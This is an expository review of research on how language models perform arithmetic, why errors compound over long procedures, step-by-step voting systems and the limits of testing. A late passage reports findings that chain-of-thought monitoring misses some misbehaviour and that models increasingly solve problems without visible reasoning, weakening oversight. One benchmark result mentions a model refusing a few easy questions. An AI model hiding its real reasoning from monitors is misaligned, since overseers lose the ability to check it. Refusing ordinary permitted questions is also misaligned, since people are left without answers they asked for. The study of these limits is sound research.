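Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate sets of units for separate digits in models adding three-digit numbers. One of these models, Llama 3 8B, reads and writes each three-digit number as a single token. They looked for units whose activations depended mainly on the digits in one column, then swapped those units' activations between sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so moving the ones-column activations from the second sum into the first should give 573.

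In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer 51 per cent of the time for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. These rates are for the cut-off that worked best for each digit. The circuits are also large, and in Llama 3 8B they include about 60 per cent of the model's units in the layers studied. The swaps seldom changed the wrong digit, which is good evidence that the columns are partly separate, but much of the calculation remains unexplained.

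The main sums in this experiment needed no carries. In a follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues took the units-column activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put them into 347 + 231. If the units circuit also sent the carry, the answer would change from 578 to 582. But the probability of 572, which has the new units digit without the carry, rose much more than that of 582. The carry therefore seems to come from outside the units circuit.

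In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) studied when different kinds of information become available as Llama-3-8B-Instruct adds numbers. The model gets 97.3 per cent of sums right when the numbers have one to six digits. Yan trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read information from the activations in each of the model's 32 layers. By about layer 14, the probes could identify the form of the sum, such as a + b or a + a. Carries became easier to read from layer 14, and by layer 19 the probes could read both the carries and the sum almost perfectly. The separate digits of the result became clear only after layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

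Yan reads this sequence as evidence of calculation rather than recall, but it doesn't look much like column addition. The carries from the units, tens and hundreds columns all become readable at about the same depth, rather than one after another from right to left. The whole sum is also readable before its separate digits are. Without interventions, we can't tell whether the model uses the carries that Yan's probes found.

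### A carry that comes in degrees

In written arithmetic, a carry is a whole number, but a study of one language model's wrong answers suggests that the model represents it as something closer to a continuous value. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from left to right, so it has to predict carries from columns it hasn't reached yet.

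They defined a "carry potential", Φ, which is a weighted sum of the columns to the right of the current digit. The nearest column's total is divided by 10, the next by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry, 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. The chance of a wrong carry would then be

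P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the error, and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed error is more than x times its typical size in one direction. The data fit best with σ at about 0.05. At Φ = 1.51, the nearest whole number is almost ten times the typical error away, so mistakes should practically never happen. But if the two columns to the right add up to 9 and 8, Φ is 0.98. The true carry is 0, yet the formula gives the model about a 34 per cent chance of carrying 1. Column addition finds both cases equally easy.

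The observed mistakes did cluster near whole numbers, and the formula accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. Wen and colleagues could also change the digit by pushing the final layer's activations towards a higher or lower carry, and cases near a boundary needed a smaller push. In another test, they used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model, and corrected the digit it produced when it did not fit those two values. After this correction, about 87 per cent of digits were right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96 per cent, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5 per cent, so most of the errors came from the carry. Wen and colleagues did not find the circuit that computes the carry.

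This way of carrying would suit a network because a weighted sum can take in all the columns at once, so it needs few layers. But the third column to the right can add at most 0.027 to Φ, which is less than the typical error. If the model works like this, it can hardly use anything more than two columns away, and it should fail on a long chain of nines.

Some small networks learn an identifiable carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained transformers with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With a space between digits, three training runs got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of the answers completely right. Without spaces, a single run got 1 per cent. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space before each digit gives the network a place to prepare only that digit.

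The activations at these spaces formed a ring, and the position on the ring showed the incoming carry, which can be as large as 30 in multiplication. For the thousands digit, Satariyan and colleagues swapped the activations at one space between problems with different carries but nearly always the same column total. When they made the swap after the fifth of six layers, the digit changed to match the new carry in 84 per cent of cases. In a broader test with several sizes of carry difference, the digit shifted by the right amount 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Because the column totals matched, the swaps can't show whether the network stored the carry itself or the carry already added to the column total. The remaining mistakes were nearly always off by one, as we would expect if the network sometimes misread a position on a ring.

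### Algorithm or heuristics?

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. According to a summary by Baeumel and colleagues, Nikankin's team found a small set of units that respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 200 and 290 or one that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Each unit adds support for the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually gets the most support.

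The bag and the helix may partly be the same mechanism described at different levels of detail. A unit that responds to every fifth number has period 5, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's most important units vary with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. If one unit supports results from 90 to 99, another supports odd results and a third supports multiples of 5, only 95 is supported by all three. Baeumel and colleagues found that units for even results belonged to the ones-digit circuit, and a unit for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. They examined only a small sample of units, by eye.

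Anthropic found parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit, which is consistent with this account. If the rough path narrows 36 + 59 to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. The model doesn't need a separate carry step, because the rough size already reflects the carry.

Carrying the 1, as Claude describes doing, would give the same answers as using separate paths, so correct sums can't show which method Claude uses, but an intervention could. Suppose we replaced the last digit of 36 + 59 with that of 31 + 52, which is 3 and comes with no carry. In column addition, replacing the whole units result would also remove the carry and give 83. With separate paths, the rough size would stay near 95 and the answer would be 93. Baeumel and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Llama 3 8B and found that the carry did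 not change along with the units digit. Claude might respond differently, but the result shows that the school method is a poor default assumption about language models.

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different systems. Llama 3 8B must produce a three-digit answer in one pass, whereas Qwen3-4B produces one digit per pass and can leave the later digits for later passes. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only one operation. Satariyan and colleagues chose training examples with many carries, and they point out that nothing forced large language models to learn a systematic carry.

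The two readings still imply different errors. If a model follows one general procedure with some noise, its errors should cluster at the steps most sensitive to noise, as the carry errors in Qwen3-4B do. If it relies on many separate patterns, it should fail on inputs that none of the patterns cover. Yan cites research from 2025 in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. The models also did not always give the same answer to A + B and B + A, as they would if they followed a general rule for addition.

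Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact circuits and shallow heuristics operate side by side in the same model, so we should ask which mechanism handles a given task. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar view from the mathematics of networks whose units replace negative totals with zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Freeborn calls the result "fractured understanding", meaning that the network captures real regularities, but in fragments that are each reliable within limits and often don't match the variables people would use.

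"Algorithm" seems the right word for the small modular networks, but the evidence for language models supports a weaker claim. Researchers know roughly how GPT-J represents numbers and which layers do what, but not how it combines the numbers. When they replaced its most important units with simple periodic formulas, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with those units' actual values. An explanation this incomplete can help predict where a model will go wrong, but it can't show that the model adds every pair of numbers correctly.

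### Networks that calculate exactly

Neural networks can still calculate exactly. When adding two binary digits x and y, a single unit can find the carry by computing x + y − 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. This gives 1 if both digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice the carry from x + y gives the digit to write down. Joining copies of this small network makes a larger one that adds binary numbers of any chosen length exactly.

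Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) generalise the idea in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*. They show how to convert essentially any circuit into a network by replacing each gate, or elementary operation, with a small network that does the same job. On a digital computer, the result matches the original circuit exactly, even when a number becomes too large to store and wraps around. The network needs roughly as many units as the circuit has gates, which Kratsios and colleagues describe as trading running time for size.

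Programmers can also compile a program directly into a transformer. RASP, a programming language from 2021, has operations that correspond to what attention heads and the layers between them can do. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The resulting network follows steps that a person wrote, so an argument that the program is correct also applies to the network, provided the compiler works. Researchers can use compiled networks to test interpretability methods, because they already know which procedure the method should find.

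In these cases people chose the weights. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove that training can also produce exact addition, under special conditions. Each training example isolates one local rule, such as what to do when both digits in a column are 1, instead of showing a complete sum. For two ten-digit binary numbers, 40 examples cover about a million possible sums.

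The trained network applies the rules to all columns at once. A loop outside it rounds the outputs to 0 or 1 and feeds them back in. The computation alternates between adding digits and moving carries one column to the left, and takes at most 20 rounds for ten-digit numbers. The proof applies to networks with infinitely many units in their hidden layer. It relies on averaging the outputs of many separately trained copies, so that random differences between them rarely affect the rounding. Back de Luca and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers require retraining.

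Much of the exactness comes from the loop, which provides as many steps as the sum needs, and the rounding, which restores clean symbols after each step. A language model that writes out its working gets some of the same benefit, because choosing a token is a kind of rounding and each token adds another pass through the layers. The small multiplication model of Satariyan and colleagues reached at most 89 per cent when it had to answer at once, but 100 per cent when it could write out the intermediate steps. However, a wrong token is as clean a symbol as a right one, so later steps will build on the error.

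## Can a language model carry out a long procedure without error?

Each step a model writes out is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the result, then a procedure of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the model would complete 10 steps without error about 90 per cent of the time, 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, and 196 steps 14 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, it would complete 196 steps without error about once in 23,000 tries.

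A model can therefore score very well on short problems and still be almost certain to fail on long ones. But small improvements in accuracy per step make a large difference. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the success rate over 196 steps from 14 to 82 per cent.

### Noise or a collapse of reasoning?

Language models have failed on long procedures, and some researchers saw this as a sign of something worse than occasional slips. After experiments with multiplication and other problems, Nouha Dziri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models lack the capacity to compose many simple operations. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Success rates fell to zero as the number of disks grew,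 and the team suggested that the models' reasoning collapsed beyond a threshold. Explaining the method in the prompt hardly helped, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) recount in *LEAD*. Yet the same models could write a program that solved the puzzle, so they could apparently produce the method but not carry it out reliably.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that models make mistakes in long procedures because small errors in attention accumulate. At each step of a task such as addition, a model needs information from only a few earlier tokens, but its attention heads also pick up a little from irrelevant ones. This shifts the activations from which the model chooses its next token, and the shift grows as the text gets longer. A small shift doesn't change the choice, but once the shift passes a threshold, the model picks a wrong token.

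For a task of length c, such as adding two c-digit numbers, they predict the accuracy

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral continued to infinity. The parameters q and r depend on the model and the prompt. Roughly, q is the number of directions in which the activations can shift towards a plausible wrong token, and r measures the noise. The average square of the largest shift during a run is rc² times the square of the threshold, so mistakes become common when c approaches 1/√r.

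If q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this version, with r = 0.0001, to a constant error rate per step that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Accuracy with accumulating noise | Accuracy with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

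As noise accumulates, accuracy stays level and then falls steeply. This can look like a sudden collapse, even though the noise has grown steadily.

The formula rests on four assumptions. The first is that the model handles the task like a small, ideal transformer whose weights are slightly wrong, and that this transformer is the same at every length. The second is that a wrong token appears exactly when the shift passes the threshold, the third is that the shifts follow a bell curve, and the fourth is that their typical size grows in proportion to c. Raju and Netrapalli justify the fourth by noting that the same few digits keep recurring, so the errors they cause can add up instead of cancelling out. If the errors were independent, the typical shift would grow only with the square root of c. That version of the formula fitted the data about equally well, and they rejected it mainly because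 it gave values of q that were hard to interpret. Their tests therefore don't settle how the errors accumulate.

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Towers of Hanoi, multiplication, and three forms of addition. In the Hanoi task, they shuffled the disks' labels so that memorised solutions wouldn't help, and supplied a rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. Since the models didn't have to work out a method, they attribute the fall to accumulated noise.

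The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, and the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. When they made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit method, its accuracy fitted the curve, but the best value of q was 0.56, which is not a plausible number of directions.

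The good fits are evidence that performance declines smoothly with length, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause, because Raju and Netrapalli chose r and q separately for each model and task and did not examine the models' internal computations. One of their experiments, however, supports their explanation. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit with its place before multiplying, which should make it easier to attend to the right digits. Its accuracy rose above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt, and the length at which mistakes become common, 1/√r, rose from about 7 digits to about 16.

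### Voting on every step

If the mistakes are mostly noise, repeating each step should remove them. In 1952, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and taking majorities. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models in a system called MAKER.

MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every step. In the Towers of Hanoi, each call receives the rules, the method, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The method is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns one move and the resulting position. Conventional software repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer to the next step.

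Suppose the right answer has probability p on each vote and competes with a single wrong answer. The probability that the right one wins is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead and is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. With p = 0.99, the odds that an answer k votes ahead is right are therefore 99ᵏ to 1.

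The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. If a model has the same probability p of getting each move right, and its errors are independent, its chance of making all of those moves without error is p¹˒⁰⁴⁸˒⁵⁷⁵.

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per move after voting | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
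| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

With a lead of three, we should still expect about one mistake in the whole run. Requiring a lead of four makes a mistake unlikely and adds only about one call per move on average. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The steps have to be small, though, because if each call covered several moves, votes would have to agree on the whole sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed would then grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

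MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that made few enough mistakes on single moves for k = 3 to suffice. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Earlier, models working alone had usually succeeded only with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle perfectly, and they told the model which method to use. Their result shows that repetition can remove slips from a long series of simple, clearly defined steps. Voting may be harder to use when the model has to work out the steps itself. It may also be harder when correct answers can differ in wording, because this version of MAKER counts votes as the same only if they match exactly.

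### When the votes share a mistake

The formula assumes that votes are independent and that every step is equally easy. If the model gets a particular position wrong more than half the time, voting makes an error more likely. With p = 0.4, the right answer wins only 23 per cent of the time at k = 3 and less than 2 per cent at k = 10.

In MAKER's run, the model sometimes seemed to repeat the same mistake across votes. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. In two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. The answers then put the moved disk at different ends of the stack, so they counted as different votes. Across the run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly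 formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since about 10 per cent of answers that long were wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé found a puzzle on which voting fails much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two groups of n pieces along a row by sliding and jumping them, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the model o4-mini the method, made a separate call for each move and required a lead of three votes, but did not discard suspicious answers. The model solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of runs with n = 11, 16 per cent with n = 12 and none with n = 13. With n = 13 the puzzle takes only 195 moves, but o4-mini got some of those moves wrong more than half the time.

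Their own method, LEAD, takes several votes on the next move and accepts the move if the votes are unanimous. If they aren't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system counts what these predictions imply for the disputed move. Success rates for the three sizes rose to 100, 56 and 76 per cent. Looking ahead sometimes exposes a mistake that is hard to see from one position. Different models had trouble with different moves, so combining models might help. But anyone who uses voting on a new task needs evidence about its hardest steps as well as its average error rate.

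### Carrying a calculation through 196 calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether a single model could keep exact values over a long procedure. The test used MD5, a method for turning a message into a 128-bit number called a digest. MD5 updates four 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds, and one wrong bit in any round changes the digest unpredictably, so a model can't guess the right result. In the first version of the test, conventional software did the arithmetic. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to make 196 calls to this software in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next.

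| Company running the model | Right digest | Wrong digest | No digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 21 | 13 | 71 |
| Groq | 0 | 2 | 71 |

Pai and Xian give a success rate of 62 per cent for Fireworks, counting only the 34 runs that produced a digest. Across all 105 runs, the rate was 20 per cent. Neither figure is a fair estimate, because the first leaves out runs in which the model looped or stopped early, and the second counts runs that the researchers aborted during development as failures. With only 34 completed runs, chance could shift the 62 per cent by about 16 points in either direction. Pai and Xian treat their counts as provisional.

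They present the result as evidence against the pessimistic pⁿ estimate. It shows that a fairly small model can complete the procedure, but not that mistakes have stopped compounding. If errors are independent, a 62 per cent success rate over 196 calls corresponds to about 99.75 per cent per call.

The companies ran the same weights, so Pai and Xian attribute the difference between the companies to how they served the model. gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel, and the software can return that reasoning to the model at the next turn or leave it out. When the software left it out, the success rate fell sharply. When Pai and Xian put exactly the same text in the model's visible messages instead, the model still failed, usually within the first 24 calls. Claims about what this model can do should therefore specify the software around it as well as the weights.

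In a second version, more copies of gpt-oss-120b replaced the arithmetic software, with three votes on each operation. Pai and Xian report that the models could compute the digest this way, but don't say how many runs succeeded. Voting corrected most arithmetic mistakes, and most of the remaining failures came from the model that carried the four numbers. Some of its mistakes were systematic. In seven long runs, all unsuccessful, it skipped rounds 40 to 47. Repeating a run might well reproduce a mistake like that.

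### Are the written steps the computation?

In MAKER, each model call receives only the position and move that the previous call passed on. The written position is therefore the state of the procedure, and changing it would change what follows. Within a single long answer, however, the model can also use activations from earlier tokens, so it may compute a value without writing it down or write a step that has no effect on its answer.

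*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) compared the written steps of 15 open models with their answers, but did not test the leading commercial models. Each model received two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 steps, each of which combined two earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The share of correct first answers fell from 63 per cent with 5 steps to 20 per cent with 95. For ten models that usually showed their working, the average share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89 to 28 per cent. Most first mistakes were arithmetic errors, but wrong values and skipped steps became more common as the procedures grew longer.

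Panda and colleagues labelled an output "exact" if it contained the same number of steps as the procedure. Only 36.9 per cent of these outputs had every step right. An output with the right number of steps is therefore poor evidence that the model carried out the procedure correctly.

In seven of the models, between 12 and 20 per cent of examples had a correct answer despite a wrong step. Some of these errors may be harmless, since the final value doesn't always depend on every earlier one. In other cases, the model may have reached the answer through steps it didn't write down. gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer near the start of its output, without writing the intermediate steps.

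Written steps can still be very good evidence that the answer is correct, as Turing's column totals were. If a person or a simple program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones and that the last step gives the answer, then the answer is correct, however the model produced it. When the steps are in ordinary prose, people often leave this checking to another AI model, which can also make mistakes.

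The same check does not establish a claim about the mechanism, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed. To find out whether a model uses a written step, researchers can intervene on it, as they do on activations, by replacing a 12 with a 13 in the working and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If it does, they learn only that the model uses the altered text, since it might have calculated the original 12 by a different method from the one it described.

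If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, then those steps must be part of its computation. This is one reason to hope that people can oversee models by reading their reasoning. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many organisations, warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less useful as models change.

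The argument now covers fewer problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One change is that models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. When such a model writes out its working for a problem it could solve without doing so,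 every line may be correct even if the text played no part in finding the answer.

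## How much can testing establish?

A model's written reasoning can be correct without having produced its answer, and researchers can rarely say which procedure a large model's activations carry out. Most of the evidence about a model therefore comes from testing it on examples and checking the results. Statisticians can calculate how strongly correct results on some inputs support a claim about others. But the calculation depends on how the tester chose the inputs, and it doesn't cover inputs of an untested kind.

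### A thousand tests without a failure

A model that correctly answers 1,000 randomly chosen sums could still have a failure rate above zero. If a model fails on a share p of such sums, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 400 sums would pass all 1,000 tests about 8 per cent of the time, so a perfect score doesn't rule it out. A model with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time, so 0.3 per cent is the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

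After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This is because the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 6 per cent.

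A tester needs about three billion tests without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails less than once in a billion uses. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such testing would take for systems like aircraft controls. If the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, the system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, which is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the target would take about three times as long, without a failure.

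Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. Even if such trends continued indefinitely, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the six programs in the experiment. Testing takes much less time for a system that rarely receives an input and can process each one quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months.

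Companies can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so they could collect three billion answers, but checking those answers is harder. A conventional program can check sums, but no program can reliably check summaries of letters. Retraining also changes the weights, so tests passed before retraining are evidence about a different model. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that people can claim "relatively modest" levels of reliability on scientific grounds.

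### Do the tests resemble use?

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests. If a tester picks whole numbers at random below ten billion, nine out of ten will have ten digits, and a sum like 36 + 59 will practically never come up. Some of the hardest sums are also very unlikely to come up. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry from the units column passes through all nine other columns, which happens in about one random sum in two billion. A model that handles carries through at most six columns would get this sum wrong but would almost certainly pass 1,000 random tests.

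Tests that match how a model is used can also stop matching later, if people start asking for different things or an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. The record of past successes that reliabilists rely on has the same weakness. And if the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers.

A thousand rewordings of one question provide less evidence than a thousand independent questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied how much models vary between repeated tries and between similar questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

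Single-try accuracy is the share of these answers that are right. The consistency score for a question is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all right. If c of the six are right, it is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83 per cent. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer, so the consistency score is 33 per cent. The score for a family is the product of its four questions' scores. A model that got every question in a family right five times out of six would score about 1 per cent.

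The five most consistent models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86 per cent. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on family scores, partly because it refused to answer a few questions.

A family counts as correct only if all 16 of its answers are correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would give it a family score of about 70 per cent. It actually scored 92.4 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. A tester therefore learns little by repeating a question to such a model, and taking the majority answer would not correct its mistakes.

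A correct answer is limited evidence that a model can answer even very similar questions, so testers learn more by also changing the question slightly. In one test, questions were grouped into families of four similar questions. Among the 12 most consistent models, most families with any wrong answers had them on only one question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but few failed on the other three.

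Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. We can use the resulting scores to compare models on such questions, but not to estimate how often a model fails at easy tasks in everyday use.

### Plus and quus

Testers can reduce these problems by choosing inputs more carefully, but they can still test only finitely many. Saul Kripke's puzzle about "quus", which Manganini used to ask what makes an answer correct, also shows what finite testing leaves open. In the puzzle, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum she has done before fits both functions. The cut-off could be any larger number, with any result beyond it, so her record fits infinitely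 many functions.

Kripke asked what fact about a person makes it true that she meant addition by "plus." A trained network's weights are fixed, so there is at least a fact about what it will output, and anyone can run 68 + 57 to see the result. But nobody can run every sum, and the sums already run don't determine the rest. A network has no line of code where a reader could spot a change of rule at 57. Training reduces the loss only on the examples it uses, so it doesn't directly prevent strange results on others.

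Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models and consider several replies. One is that a system has a disposition to add, which covers cases it has not met. They answer that this leaves open whether the disposition is to add or to "quadd". Kripke's own solution was that a community keeps correcting its members' use of a word. Barman and colleagues point out that a model in a test faces only a fixed record of past judgements. They also note that a community's corrections settle which answer is right but don't explain what enables someone to give it.

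Addition is simpler than quus, which is a good reason to doubt that a network has an arbitrary cut-off at 57, especially if training tends to find compressible solutions. But a function that is simple for people may not be simple for a network. In a network with a fixed number of layers, a rule that tracks carries across only a few columns may need fewer units than one that tracks them across any number. Both rules fit short sums equally well, so a preference for simplicity could lead training to the wrong one.

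Designers can also build assumptions into a network so that fewer functions are possible. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can achieve. Suppose we know that a function turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2] and has two symmetries. First, if we replace items in the input list with others, the same replacements appear in the output. Second, we can delete every copy of an item before or after applying the function and get the same result.

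These facts determine the result for [2, 4, 3]. Deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must come before 2 in the answer. Deleting the 3 leaves [2, 4], so 4 must come before 2. Deleting the 2 leaves [4, 3], so 3 must come before 4. The answer must therefore be [3, 4, 2]. The same reasoning works for longer lists, so one example of length two shows that the function reverses every list. This conclusion depends mostly on the symmetries, though, and Lewis and colleagues accept that a sceptic could question those too. A tester who has only seen a network's answers doesn't know that the symmetries will hold on longer lists.

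### What happens beyond the trained lengths

Some real networks stop adding correctly, as the invented function quus does. Barman and colleagues took six existing language models, with between about 120 million and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on addition. They then tested the models on numbers slightly longer than any in this training. Two of the smallest models got only about a third of the sums right even at the trained lengths. The table shows three of the others, along with a second version of one model that received labels showing each digit's column.

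| Model | Longest numbers in training | Right at trained lengths | Right with 1–2 more digits | Right with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |

Testing Llama-3.2-1B only on numbers of up to 15 digits would have given no warning that it would fail almost completely at 16. The column labels helped a great deal, but a large gap remained. The labels contain no instructions for carrying, but they make it easier to line up digits, which is the kind of built-in assumption that Lewis and colleagues studied.

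Barman and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure to learn the rule. They acknowledge that the models may instead be unable to represent longer numbers properly, and that their experiment can't fully distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters to someone trying to improve the models, but in either case the claim that the models add numbers of any length is false.

Barman and colleagues trained only four small transformers from scratch, on sequences of up to 40 numbers. After each number, the models had to output whether all the numbers so far were positive. Two of them also learned to output the current state at each step. These two stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others, but all four eventually failed as the sequences got longer.

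### Forming a rule and applying it

In a separate set of experiments, Barman and colleagues tested ten open models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters, as their developers had released them. None is among today's leading models. The experiments distinguished between two abilities needed for a correct answer, finding the rule and using it.

The test used 214 pairs of story problems, and the two problems in each pair had the same structure. In one pair, the first problem describes a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write a formula for her income, here (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each.

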